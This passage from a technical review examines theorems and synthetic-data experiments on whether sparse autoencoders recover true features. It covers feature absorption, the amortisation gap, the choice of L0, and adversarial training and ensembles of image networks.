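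The default version divides the neurons into ten groups, with target activation rates from 10% down to 0.1%, because one target would not suit both common and rare features. According to the theory, if three equally strong atoms are active in each input, a neuron should be active more often than its atom appears, but not much more. For an atom in 1% of inputs, the neuron should be active on roughly 1% to 4.6% of inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. A neuron active on 10% of inputs would therefore be a poor detector for that atom.

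### What the theorem proves about training

The proof about the training path (Theorem 6.1) covers a simpler algorithm with a single group:

- *Gaussian atoms.* Every entry of every atom is an independent standard Gaussian number.
- *Fixed bias.* All neurons share one negative bias b that never changes. With Gaussian atoms the neurons' readings stay approximately Gaussian, so a fixed bias also fixes how often a neuron is active.
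- *Output scale near zero.* The factor aᵢ that multiplies each neuron's output is vanishingly small, and the algorithm rescales the gradient to compensate.

It also replaces ReLU with a smooth version, removes the centring vector b₀ and rescales each weight vector to length 1 after every step.

The small output scale is the most drastic change. The autoencoder outputs almost nothing, so the reconstruction error is always nearly the whole input. Each neuron therefore moves towards the inputs that activate it, weighted by how strongly they activate it, independently of the other neurons. If most of those inputs contain atom 1, the neuron moves towards atom 1, as in the averaging argument above.

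This happens fast. Ignoring noise and constants, the analysis bounds the cosine similarity c between a neuron and its atom after one step by

1/c_new ≤ 1 + (p / (f·d)) · 1/c_old,

where p is the share of inputs on which the neuron is active, f is the share that contain the atom, and d is the number of dimensions. Suppose d = 1,000, the neuron is active ten times as often as its atom appears, and c starts at 0.1. The bound gives 0.91 after one step and 0.99 after two.

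The theorem guarantees that after a constant number of steps, every atom has its own neuron with a cosine similarity of 1 − o(1). The number of steps matters because each one makes the weights depend a little more on the dictionary. After only a few steps, most of the dictionary is still independent of the weights, which keeps the readings approximately Gaussian. Chen and colleagues think that incoherence might be enough without Gaussian atoms, but they have not proved it.

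All atoms must also appear equally often, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem does not restrict neurons that are not matched to an atom, and it does not show that the trained autoencoder reconstructs its inputs.

### How many neurons the theorem requires

Chen and colleagues start from random weights, rather than a warm start like that of Arora and colleagues, and use a very large number of neurons so that some start well placed by chance. Two requirements determine how many neurons are needed.

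First, each atom needs a neuron that it can activate by itself. At initialization, the inner product of a neuron's weights with a given atom is a standard Gaussian. With m neurons and n atoms, we can assign each atom a separate neuron whose inner product with it is about √(2 log(m/n)). If three equally strong atoms are active in each input, each has strength 1/√3, or 0.58. Each active atom then adds about 0.58·√(2 log(m/n)) to its neuron's pre-activation, and this contribution must exceed the size of the bias.

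Second, no other atom should be able to do the same. The proof bounds the neuron's inner product with every other atom by about 2√(log n), so the bias must be at least 0.58·2√(log n) in size. Both requirements can hold only if √(2 log(m/n)) is at least 2√(log n), which means

m ≥ n³.

For 256 atoms, that is about 16.8 million neurons. In the simulations on co-occurrence, about 8,000 times fewer neurons (2,048) were enough to recover most of the 256 atoms when co-occurrence was low.

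Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to an interaction between neurons that the proof leaves out. At a normal output scale, a neuron that has learned an atom subtracts it from the error, so other neurons can no longer reduce the error by learning it. In the proof, any number of neurons may learn the same atom, and chance alone determines whether every atom is learned.

The required number of neurons grows quickly with the number of active atoms. For s equally strong atoms, the conditions give about n^((s+3)/2) neurons when s is at least 3. With 256 atoms and seven active, that is about a trillion neurons. With 10,000 atoms and 28 active, as in the running example for supervised training, it is about 10⁶². Fewer neurons are required if an atom is sometimes much stronger than the other active atoms, because a less lucky neuron can then learn it.

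The theorem also excludes inputs with only one or two active atoms, even though these are the easiest case for uniqueness. An atom of strength 0.71 can raise the reading of a neuron assigned to a different atom by as much as the largest bias the theorem allows. The exclusion probably comes from the method of proof, because nothing suggests that such data are hard to learn from.

### The best reconstruction can lose features

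Chen and colleagues show where one modified algorithm ends up. A different approach is to ask whether the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error in the first place. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study this optimum for an autoencoder with the same directions for reading and writing, no biases and no sparsity penalty:

L(W) = E‖Mz − Wᵀ ReLU(WMz)‖².

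The atoms are the columns of M, and each entry of the code z is zero with probability S, independently of the others. Their Theorem 1 covers atoms that share dimensions as opposite pairs or as equally spaced shapes such as triangles. It claims that the loss is lowest when the rows of W are the true atoms. The recovered code is then ReLU(MᵀMz), which can be quite different from z. The paper gives two examples, both with three atoms in two dimensions:

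| Atoms | True code | Activation | Recovered code | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | (0.5, 0.2) |
| (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5), (−0.87, −0.5) | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.17, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) | (0, 0.3) |

In the first example, feature 2 is the strongest, but it shrinks to 0.2 and ends up weaker than feature 1. Feature 3 disappears. In the second example, two of the three features disappear.

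In the first example, features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions and largely cancel, so the codes (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation. The autoencoder returned the sparser code, but no method that receives only the activation could tell which one produced it.

The theorem cannot be right as stated for the triangle. An autoencoder with four latents, in the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), reproduces every activation exactly, because any number u equals ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u). Its loss is zero, while the true atoms leave an error of 0.17 in the example. The printed proof shows only that the errors of the true dictionary average to zero, which is not enough to prove that the dictionary is a minimum of the loss.

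An autoencoder with at least 2d latents and no pressure towards sparsity can reconstruct any input perfectly using only the coordinate axes, whatever the features are. This solution may need as many as d active latents per input, so a sparsity penalty or a TopK rule would discourage it, but the theorem includes neither.

### Recovery at extreme sparsity

Theorems 2 and 3, the paper's positive results, apply as S goes to 1, when almost every input that contains any feature contains exactly one. If no two atoms have a positive inner product, the true dictionary reconstructs such inputs perfectly and the recovered code is exact. If there are also as many latents as atoms, the paper concludes that the true dictionary is the only optimum, up to the order of its atoms.

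This level of sparsity is extreme. With 10,000 features, each active on one input in 100,000, about 90% of inputs would contain no feature at all, and about 5% of the remaining inputs would still contain more than one.

The condition on the atoms is also restrictive, because in d dimensions at most 2d vectors can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative. The theorems therefore cover at most two features per dimension and exclude the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues observed, where neighbouring atoms have an inner product of 0.31. A bias could remove this interference when one feature is active, and Cui and colleagues note that TopK can sometimes do so too.

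### Reweighting the reconstruction error

The gap between a good reconstruction and a correct code is easy to calculate. Let r = z − ẑ be the error in the recovered code. When the rows of W are the true atoms, the reconstruction error is ‖Mr‖², so

‖Mr‖² − ‖r‖² = rᵀ(MᵀM − I)r.

In the first example, r = (0, 0.8, 0.8). The squared error in the code is 1.28, but the reconstruction error is zero because the two mistakes cancel.

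Cui and colleagues propose multiplying the error in each activation coordinate i by a weight γᵢ in the loss. Coordinates shared by several features get smaller weights, so that the reconstruction error follows the error in the code more closely. Since the true features are unknown, they estimate how mixed a coordinate is from quantities such as its variance. They report higher interpretability scores on language models.

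This remedy has little theoretical support. In the first example the reconstruction error is zero in every coordinate, so no choice of weights can make the loss penalize the mistake. In general, the weights can only change how much the loss counts errors already present in the reconstruction. The formula for the weighted loss also assumes that the rows of W are still the true atoms, so it does not establish where the new optimum is.

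### Zero loss without the features, and places to get stuck

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study the loss landscape instead. Their framework also covers *transcoders*, which predict the output of part of a network from its input, and *crosscoders*, which reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. All of these models encode an activation with a matrix W_E and a sparse activation function, then decode the result with a second matrix W_D.

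The analysis replaces the true loss with a simpler one, in which each feature appears alone:

L̃ = Σⱼ cⱼ ‖tⱼ − W_D σ(W_E Mⱼ)‖².

Here tⱼ is the target for feature j (the atom itself, for an autoencoder), σ is the activation function, and cⱼ depends on how often feature j appears alone and how strong it is. The paper bounds the difference between the two losses by n²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest error on any input. It allows 1 − S to be as large as 1/n, but then the bound equals C, which the loss can never exceed. The approximation is informative only when features are much rarer than this, close to the limit that Cui and colleagues study.

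In this simplified setting, the loss is zero exactly when every target is reproduced. If there are more latents than features, many pairs of matrices achieve this, and some, such as those that use the coordinate axes, contain none of the true directions. This fits the uniqueness result of Cui and colleagues, which requires the number of latents to equal the number of features. Researchers cannot ensure that equality when they don't know how many features there are.

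The other main result, proved by Tang and colleagues, is that the simplified loss is *biconvex* in the encoder and the decoder, as long as the set of features that activates each latent does not change. This means the loss is convex in each one while the other is fixed. For example, (1 − uv)² is convex in u for any fixed v and in v for any fixed u. It is not convex in both together, because it is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but equals 1 halfway between them.

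A biconvex function can have *partial minima*, points where changing either variable alone cannot lower the function. The point (0, 0) in the example is one, because the value is 1 for every u when v = 0 and for every v when u = 0. Theorem 3.6 shows that such points are common in the simplified loss. Whenever an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that some latent responds to several features, there is a partial minimum with that division and a positive loss.

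The paper illustrates this with two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. Latent 1 responds equally to both features and always outputs their average, while latent 2 has zero weights and never activates. The loss is 1, although a loss of zero is possible. In this case no small change to the weights lowers the loss, so gradient descent would stay there.

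But training need not get stuck at a partial minimum. For example, (0, 0) is a partial minimum of (1 − uv)², yet a small step that increases both u and v lowers the value. Theorem 3.6 shows that many partial minima exist, but not that they are local minima when both matrices change together, or that training from a random start reaches them.

### Absorption, dead latents and anchoring

Tang and colleagues use this picture to explain two problems common in trained autoencoders. One is *dead latents*, which never activate. Researchers often deal with them by *resampling*, which restarts them in directions that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. In this account, resampling moves the weights away from a partial minimum. It also lowered the final loss in a training run on activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

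The other problem is *feature absorption*. For example, a latent that should respond to all dogs may not activate for border collies because another latent responds to them instead. Theorem 3.8 shows that if an encoder can have one latent for all the breeds, it can also have one for a single breed and another for the rest. The second arrangement can therefore be a partial minimum too. This explains why absorption is possible, but not why it is common, since the theorem does not compare how likely training is to reach each arrangement. The simplified loss also treats "dog" as a group of breeds and not as a feature with its own atom. If "dog" had its own atom, it would always appear together with a breed, and the simplified loss does not account for features that appear together.

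The proposed remedy, *feature anchoring*, reduces the number of possible solutions by adding a penalty that pulls some latents towards known feature directions, in both the encoder and the decoder. When the true features are unavailable, the method instead uses the average activation over examples with the same label. In a synthetic test, anchoring raised a TopK autoencoder's recovery of the unanchored features from 84.9% to 87.6%. Each of the 1,000 features was active on 1% of inputs, so about ten were active at a time. The theory requires features at least ten times rarer, so this result does not test it directly.

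### What a one-step encoder cannot compute

Even an autoencoder with the true atoms may compute the wrong codes, because its encoder applies one linear map and a threshold to every input instead of searching for the best sparse code. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the *amortisation gap*.

In the triangle example, suppose the true code is (0.4, 0.2, 0), which again produces the activation (0.17, 0.3). No other code with nonnegative entries and at most two active atoms produces this activation. The encoder whose weights are the atoms returns (0.3, 0, 0), so it misses feature 2.

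No other choice of encoder weights would solve this. Any two of the three atoms are 120 degrees apart, and the correct code always uses the two atoms on either side of the activation. It therefore uses atom 1 for every activation within 120 degrees of that atom, which is two thirds of the plane. But if the encoder thresholds a linear function of the activation, a latent that is not always on or always off can be on only in a half-plane, whatever its weights and bias.

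*Orthogonal matching pursuit*, a classical search method, recovers the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) exactly. It first picks atom 1, which has the largest reading. It then subtracts the projection onto atom 1, picks atom 2 because it fits the remainder best, and solves for the strengths of both atoms together.

The gap therefore comes from the encoder's limited form, and it exists at the optimum as well as during training. Nelson and colleagues cite 2010 work by Gregor and LeCun, who used a special recurrent network to learn a good map from inputs to sparse codes, even though they had correct codes to train on. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the usual encoder is probably not expressive enough to find the codes that dictionary learning theory describes.

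The gap shrinks when interference is weak, so it matters most in layers with heavy superposition, where researchers most need a second decomposition.

### Autoencoders that agree with one another

Nelson and colleagues call an autoencoder identifiable if two independent training runs with unlimited data produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the atoms. This agreement is necessary for recovering the true features but does not establish that the autoencoder has found them. They set aside the question of recovery.

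Both parts of the definition matter because the paper's impossibility result shows that two encoders can share a dictionary and still assign different codes to the same inputs. The paper identifies two obstacles to agreement besides the weak encoder.

The first is that latents cannot have negative activations, so an autoencoder often learns two nearly opposite atoms, v and −v, for the two ends of one direction. This breaks the restricted isometry property, because a code with strength 1 on both atoms has a squared length of 2 but reconstructs to nearly zero. The identifiable autoencoder uses a rule from Zhu and co-authors that keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, with their signs, so one atom can represent both ends.

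This conflicts with the assumption of Chen and colleagues that codes are never negative. They argue that the opposite of a feature usually means something unrelated. If a network stores two unrelated features in opposite directions, as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues did, the new rule merges them into one atom. The sign of the code still separates them, but a researcher who labels each atom with a single concept would miss one.

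The second obstacle is that nobody knew whether learned dictionaries satisfy the restricted isometry property. Nelson and colleagues use a weaker version of the property. Given two inputs, it requires every code that uses only atoms appearing in at least one of the two inputs' codes to keep roughly its length when decoded. Researchers can measure this on a trained autoencoder, and the paper reports that dictionaries learned in practice approximately satisfy it.

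Their Theorem 3.6 proves that the codes are then nearly identifiable, provided that the reconstruction error is also low, the data are densely sampled, and there is enough variety in which atoms occur together. The theorem describes solutions that already meet these conditions and does not show that gradient descent will reach one.

The low reconstruction error is essential. The coordinate axes are perpendicular, so they satisfy the isometry property exactly, and every training run could agree on them. They fail only because a few axes cannot reconstruct the activations well. The same would be true of any other wrong dictionary with these properties, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations with few active latents.

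## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

The theorems about sparse autoencoders cover simplified algorithms or idealised data, so they don't establish how well ordinary training recovers features. Only simulations with planted features can test this directly, because nobody knows the dictionary M of a language model. Simulations can also test the substitute measures that researchers use on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests them using deliberately damaged autoencoders and a "perfect oracle" built from the true features.

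### Scoring a learned dictionary

Chen and colleagues score each neuron by its maximum cosine similarity with any atom, and the whole network by its feature recovery rate, the share of atoms that at least one neuron matches. If every neuron exactly matches the same one of 256 atoms, each neuron has a similarity of 1, but the recovery rate is only 1/256.

A similarity is hard to judge without a chance baseline. In 48 dimensions, the best of 2,048 random directions has a similarity of about 0.5 with a given atom. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random directions has a similarity of only about 0.13.

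The scores also rely on the atoms being well separated. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) notes that one learned direction can resemble several true ones if the true ones are highly correlated. For example, if two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the direction halfway between them has a similarity of 0.949 with each. A single latent with that direction would pass Chen and colleagues' cut-off of 0.946 for both atoms. Some researchers prevent this double counting by pairing each latent with at most one atom. The average similarity of the pairs is the *matched similarity*.

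### Co-occurrence, frequency and width

In Chen and colleagues' simulation with 256 atoms in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply near a co-occurrence of 1/16. Below that level, the distribution of the neurons' similarities has a clear peak of neurons that have found an atom, and at 1/16 the peak is gone. If the three atoms in each input were chosen independently, each atom would appear in about 1/128 of the inputs containing any other given atom, so training tolerates co-occurrence up to roughly eight times the chance level.

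In simulations with 384 atoms in 100 dimensions, Chen and colleagues used at most three neurons per atom, far fewer than their theorem requires. But the width needed grew exponentially as each atom's share of the input shrank, as the theory predicts.

In another experiment, half of the atoms were rarer than the rest. When the rare atoms appeared less than about 0.3 times as often as the common ones, recovery dropped significantly if all neurons had the same target activation rate. With several groups of neurons, each with its own target, the autoencoder still learned a good part of the rare atoms when they appeared less than a tenth as often as the common ones. The groups gave no clear advantage when the atoms were weak instead of rare.

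### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per input. That is 32 features per dimension, compared with about two in most earlier simulations. The autoencoders' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and 20 active per input.

They tested TopK and three other leading types of autoencoder. *BatchTopK* keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number per input can vary. *JumpReLU* sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder must rebuild the input several times, first with only its earliest latents and then with more each time.

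When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the inputs. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule, which allows fewer alternative solutions during training.

In a second data set, the rarest feature appeared in about one in 300,000 inputs and the most common in one in 16. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

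These results are possible because the feature frequencies are so unequal. By a rough calculation, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature appearances, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance by learning only those.

The equal-frequency case needs a different explanation. Even if the 3,200 latents pointed in random directions unrelated to the true features, the 20 with the largest inner products with each input, given the best strengths, would explain about two thirds of the input's squared length. With so many directions in only 100 dimensions, some always lie fairly close to the input. An explained variance of 67% is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found any of the true features.

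Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found the same gap with nearly perfect reconstruction. He planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and trained 200 ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on total activation. None recovered the full dictionary. In a typical run, the median feature's best match had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, and the codes were 10 to 28 times too dense. In one setting, about 120 of 256 latents were active on inputs that contained about six features. Another 3,300 fits used ordinary small-batch training and covered a wider range of settings, and none of them recovered the full dictionary either.

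Much of this is probably due to the encoder. Even with the true atoms, interference from the other active features would change each feature's estimated strength by about 0.5, while the true strengths are between 1 and 2, so a one-step encoder would reconstruct badly. A dense code avoids that error, and the penalties in these experiments were too small to raise its loss much.

### Hierarchy and feature absorption

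Simulations also reproduce feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate because a more specific one has taken over its role. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) produced it with four features, which were perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, all with strength 1. Feature 0 appeared in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features appeared independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all four perfectly.

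The researchers then let feature 1 appear only together with feature 0, without changing its overall frequency. The latent for feature 0 kept the right direction but no longer activated when feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 learned the sum of the two features' directions. The latents for features 2 and 3 were unaffected.

The sparsity penalty causes the absorption. With the true features, an input that contains features 0 and 1 needs two latents of strength 1, a total of 2. A single latent along (M₀ + M₁)/√2 reproduces the same input with strength √2, or 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty favours the wrong latents. The absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with feature 1. The latent for feature 0 has the correct direction, so anyone who looked only at that latent could easily miss that it does not activate on a fifth of the inputs containing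 the feature.

The Matryoshka design addresses this problem by requiring the earliest latents to reconstruct the input on their own. A general "dog" latent must then activate on border collies too, even if a later latent represents them specifically. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests this on a toy feature hierarchy, where a standard sparse autoencoder absorbed the parent features and the Matryoshka version recovered the planted features.

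Plascencia varied the share of his 256 features that formed such parent–child pairs. Nesting had almost no effect until most features were nested, and then only a mild one. This does not contradict the four-feature result, because his autoencoders had not recovered the features even without nesting, so absorption could do little further harm.

### The wrong number of active latents

Designers of an autoencoder must also choose its *L0*, the average number of latents active per input. They usually treat this choice as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with no correct value. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this view with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features' activations were correlated, and an average of 11 features were active per input.

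With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some of them but still learned many correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, yet the squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder that used the true features at the same L0. Choosing between these two by reconstruction error would therefore select the one with the wrong features.

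A small example shows why. Suppose only one latent may be active, and feature 0 is present in 80% of the inputs that contain feature 1. Both features have strength 1. A latent that outputs only M₁ misses feature 0 in those 80%, so its average squared error on inputs with feature 1 is 0.8. A latent that outputs M₁ + 0.8M₀ is off by 0.2 when both features are present and by 0.8 when feature 1 is alone, so its average squared error on the same inputs is 0.16.

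When L0 is too low, minimizing reconstruction error moves the learned dictionary away from the true one, even if training starts there. In a simulation with five features, two active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at the true solution and set L0 to 1.8. The latents for four of the features each picked up a component of the fifth, positive where the two features were positively correlated and negative where they were negatively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error when L0 is too low.

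Starting training with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low. When L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, the autoencoder still found the features, but when it was raised from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. The average overlap between latents' directions was lowest at the correct L0, so it can help detect a wrong L0 without knowledge of the true features.

### Better encoders

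*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) separated errors in the dictionary from errors in the codes. The experiments planted 3,072 to 12,288 independent features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active per input, and varied how unequal the feature frequencies were. With 3,072 equally common features, TopK's dictionary reached a matched similarity of 0.982, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.862 with the true ones. Keeping the same dictionary and searching for the best code for each input raised the correlation to 0.947. With 9,216 features, the dictionary's matched similarity was only 0.227, and the search did not improve the codes.

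They then removed the encoder and ran this search at every training step, with a penalty on overlap between atoms active in the same input. Their method recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings. In these experiments, agreement between training runs tracked recovery closely, with correlations of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. This supports using agreement as a substitute for measuring recovery when the features are unknown. Agreement is less reassuring for data like those of *Sparse but Wrong*, where a low L0 systematically pushes training towards mixtures of features, and separate runs could agree on the same mixtures.

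A more powerful encoder can also give worse results. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features are correlated, hierarchical and unequal in frequency, and about 34 are active per input. They recommend an autoencoder with only 4,096 latents because they expect real models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

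Matching pursuit autoencoders, which pick latents one at a time, reconstructed the data best but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, these autoencoders explained more variance but became less similar to the true features. They conclude that the flexible encoder exploits the overlaps. Choi and colleagues' data had independent features and one latent for each, so it is unclear whether their better results come from the easier data or the different search.

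*SynthSAEBench* also scores each latent as a detector of its closest feature. The *F1 score* combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects, and equals 1 if both are perfect. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, reaching about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders failed to extract.

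Most of the loss in Zhou and Klindt's superposition simulations came from the search for the dictionary, so encoders are not the only obstacle. Zhou and Klindt also trained classifiers with as many neurons as latent variables. Every network recovered the latents up to a linear map, but each latent got its own neuron only when the latents were sparse and non-negative and the neurons were also non-negative. This result held under moderate violations of several other assumptions, but weakened substantially when latents could be negative.

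### How much each change cost

The table compares simulations in which researchers changed one aspect of the data or the autoencoder.

| Simulation | Features / dimensions | Change | Effect on recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | 256 / 48 | Highest co-occurrence raised to 1/16 | Sharp fall in the recovery rate |
| Korznikov and colleagues, TopK | 3,200 / 100 | Equal frequencies made long-tailed | 99.9% to 43% of features |
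| Choi and colleagues, TopK | 3,072 / 768 | Four times as many features and latents | Matched similarity from 0.982 to 0.181 |
| Chanin and colleagues | 4 / 50 | One feature made to depend on another | One of four directions wrong, one latent with gaps |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, *Sparse but Wrong* | 50 / 100 | L0 lowered from 11 to 5 | All latents become mixtures |
| Plascencia | 256 / 64 | All features put in parent–child pairs | Median best similarity from 0.58 to 0.47 |
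| Plascencia | 256 / 64 | Latents doubled to 512 | Median best similarity from 0.57 to 0.71 |

Crowding and unequal frequencies harmed feature learning most in the large simulations. In the four-feature experiment, hierarchy affected only the features that were part of it, but real features may form large hierarchies. Plascencia's nesting also made the dependent features 32 times rarer, so the small effect he found combines the effects of nesting and rarity.

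Choi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed about whether autoencoders recover planted features because the results are sensitive to the data. This cannot be the whole explanation. With equally common, independent features and the correct L0, TopK succeeded at 32 features per dimension in Korznikov and colleagues' simulation but failed at 16 in Choi and colleagues', where a random dictionary would score almost as well. The second simulation should have been easier, because its data use a much smaller share of the dimensions' capacity.

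The amount of training may matter. Choi and colleagues made five passes over a million inputs, while *SynthSAEBench* recommends training on 200 million. But more training doesn't always help much. When Plascencia doubled the number of updates in his best setting for 256 latents, the median similarity rose only from 0.727 to 0.729.

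## Measurements on trained image networks

Researchers cannot count recovered atoms in an image network, so they check whether the network behaves as the theorems predict. Allen-Zhu and Li did this in 2020 and Wen and Li in 2021, mostly on the 32 × 32 pixel photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used AlexNet, an early image network with few layers, and several ResNets with up to 34 layers. All of these are small by today's standards, so the results describe the networks of that time.

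### How far adversarial training moves the neurons

If adversarial training only removes a small dense mixture, each neuron's weights should keep roughly the same direction. Allen-Zhu and Li test this with rough thresholds. For most neurons, the cosine similarity between the weights after clean training and the weights after adversarial training should be at least about 0.8, and the similarity of either to the random starting weights should be at most about 0.2. The similarity between different neurons should also be at most about 0.2.

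They tested one layer of a ResNet-34 at a time. They first trained the whole network adversarially for 50 passes through the images, then froze the layers below the chosen one and reset the rest to random weights. They trained the reset layers on clean images, then on attacked ones. After the clean stage, the network classified more than 80% of clean images correctly but none of the attacked ones. After the adversarial stage, it classified more than 65% of clean images and more than 42% of attacked images correctly. They report that the similarities in this network and in AlexNet agree with the thresholds.

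Clean training left no robustness, even though the frozen lower layers came from a robust network. This fits the theorem, in which gradient descent adds a dense mixture even to neurons that start as pure atoms. But the result also fits the view of Ilyas and co-authors that the fragile features are in the data, because robust lower layers may still pass on some fragile information that the upper layers learn to use.

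The threshold of 0.8 is loose. Removing the mixture in the worked example with 10,000 dimensions would give a similarity of 0.96. At a similarity of 0.8, the new weights' component perpendicular to the old direction is three quarters as long as their component along it.

The similarity also depends on when training stops. Allen-Zhu and Li ended the adversarial stage as soon as accuracy matched that of the first stage, usually after fewer than 50 passes. They explain in a footnote that neurons may otherwise change too much because weight decay continues to act, and that two neurons can even swap positions. The experiment shows that a much more robust network exists close to the clean-trained one, but not that long adversarial training stays close to it. It also lacks a control with an equally long extra stage of clean training, which might move the weights about as far.

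High similarity also doesn't show what adversarial training removed. Two papers from 2025 argue that networks are fragile because their features overlap in superposition. If adversarial training reduced this overlap, each neuron might also change only modestly. The theory makes a more specific prediction that researchers could test without knowing the atoms. In the two-class theorem, every neuron contains nearly the same mixture, so the changes in different neurons should be nearly parallel. With ten classes, the changes should presumably lie along a few shared directions. The published similarities don't test this prediction because they compare the weights rather than the changes.

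Another prediction is that purification should barely reduce accuracy on clean images, because the mixture hardly responds to them. A ResNet-34 trained on clean images classified 93.9% of them correctly. Further adversarial training reduced its accuracy on clean images to 83.9% when each pixel could change by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, and to 73.7% when the limit was 8/255. Adversarial training must therefore have removed or weakened something useful. These attacks may be stronger than the theorem allows, in which case the network can no longer rely on useful features that the attacker can erase. But the drop in accuracy also fits the theory that the fragile features themselves help to predict the label.

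### Sparse images and dense perturbations

Under the sparse coding model, a few learned features should be enough to rebuild an image. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on 100 photographs with Lasso, which reconstructs an image as a combination of features while keeping the coefficients small and mostly zero. Features from the first layer of an adversarially trained AlexNet gave recognisable reconstructions with on average at most 4.05% of the coefficients active. Features from clean training also gave sparse reconstructions, but less sparse than those from adversarial training.

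This is weak evidence that the features are the true atoms. Olshausen and Field had already shown that small edge-like patches can represent photographs sparsely, and many different sets of such patches would do so. Adversarial training may also make filters smoother without moving them closer to any true dictionary, and smoother filters would probably fit photographs better.

Allen-Zhu and Li used the same method on the adversarial perturbations. A clean-trained network should be vulnerable to dense perturbations that combine many features, and a purified network only to sparser ones. When they rebuilt both kinds of perturbation from the features of adversarially trained networks, the perturbations for clean-trained networks did need more features.

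However, this comparison may favour the adversarially trained network. Attackers usually compute perturbations from the gradient of the output with respect to the image, which is a weighted sum of the network's own first-layer filters. The adversarially trained network's perturbations are therefore already combinations of robust features, whereas the clean-trained network's combine different filters. Allen-Zhu and Li checked that the robust features can reproduce the clean-trained network's perturbations almost exactly, with an error below 0.00005 for AlexNet. But even an exact reconstruction can be dense because it uses the wrong filters. A fairer test would also rebuild both perturbations from the clean-trained network's features.

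They also searched for the image that most excites a given neuron by taking 2,000 gradient steps from a random image. For deep neurons in clean-trained networks, the result looked like noise, but after adversarial training it often showed recognisable shapes. Stronger attacks during training increased this effect. According to the theory, the noise comes from the dense mixture, but any fragile, fine-grained feature in the data could also produce it.

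### Ensembles of image networks

The multi-view theorems predict that networks trained from different random starts learn different features, so an ensemble should beat a single network. They also predict that training ten networks as one model will not help, and that a single network can learn from the ensemble by distillation. Allen-Zhu and Li tested all three predictions on CIFAR-100. The table shows the percentage of test images each model classified correctly. In a name such as ResNet-28-10, 28 is the number of layers and 10 is the multiple of the standard width.

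| Model | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Sum trained as one model | Distilled from ensemble | Self-distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38 | 81.13 | 73.18 | 79.03 | 78.12 |
| ResNet-34 | 71.66 | 76.85 | 68.88 | 73.74 | 73.14 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51 | 84.69 | 81.83 (four networks) | 83.81 | 83.56 |
| Kernel model of ResNet-10-4 | 31.90 (best of ten) | 38.32 | 41.47 | 31.38 | 27.64 |

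Ensembling also helps kernel models, which keep the features of their random initialization, but training the sum of the models helps more, and distillation generally doesn't help. An ensemble of kernel models gains from having more fixed features. A single kernel model can't absorb features it doesn't have, whereas a network that learns its features can. Self-distillation did improve a few of the kernel models on CIFAR-10, though, in one case from 68.3% to 70.6%.

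The poor result for summed networks agrees only roughly with the theorem, which predicts the same accuracy as a single network. The summed ResNet-28-2 did three points worse. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the sum with the same settings as one network, and those settings may not suit a model ten times larger. Ordinary widening, in which all the channels interact, raises accuracy by five points from ResNet-28-2 to ResNet-28-10. So enlarging a network can improve it, whether or not the gain comes from learning more views.

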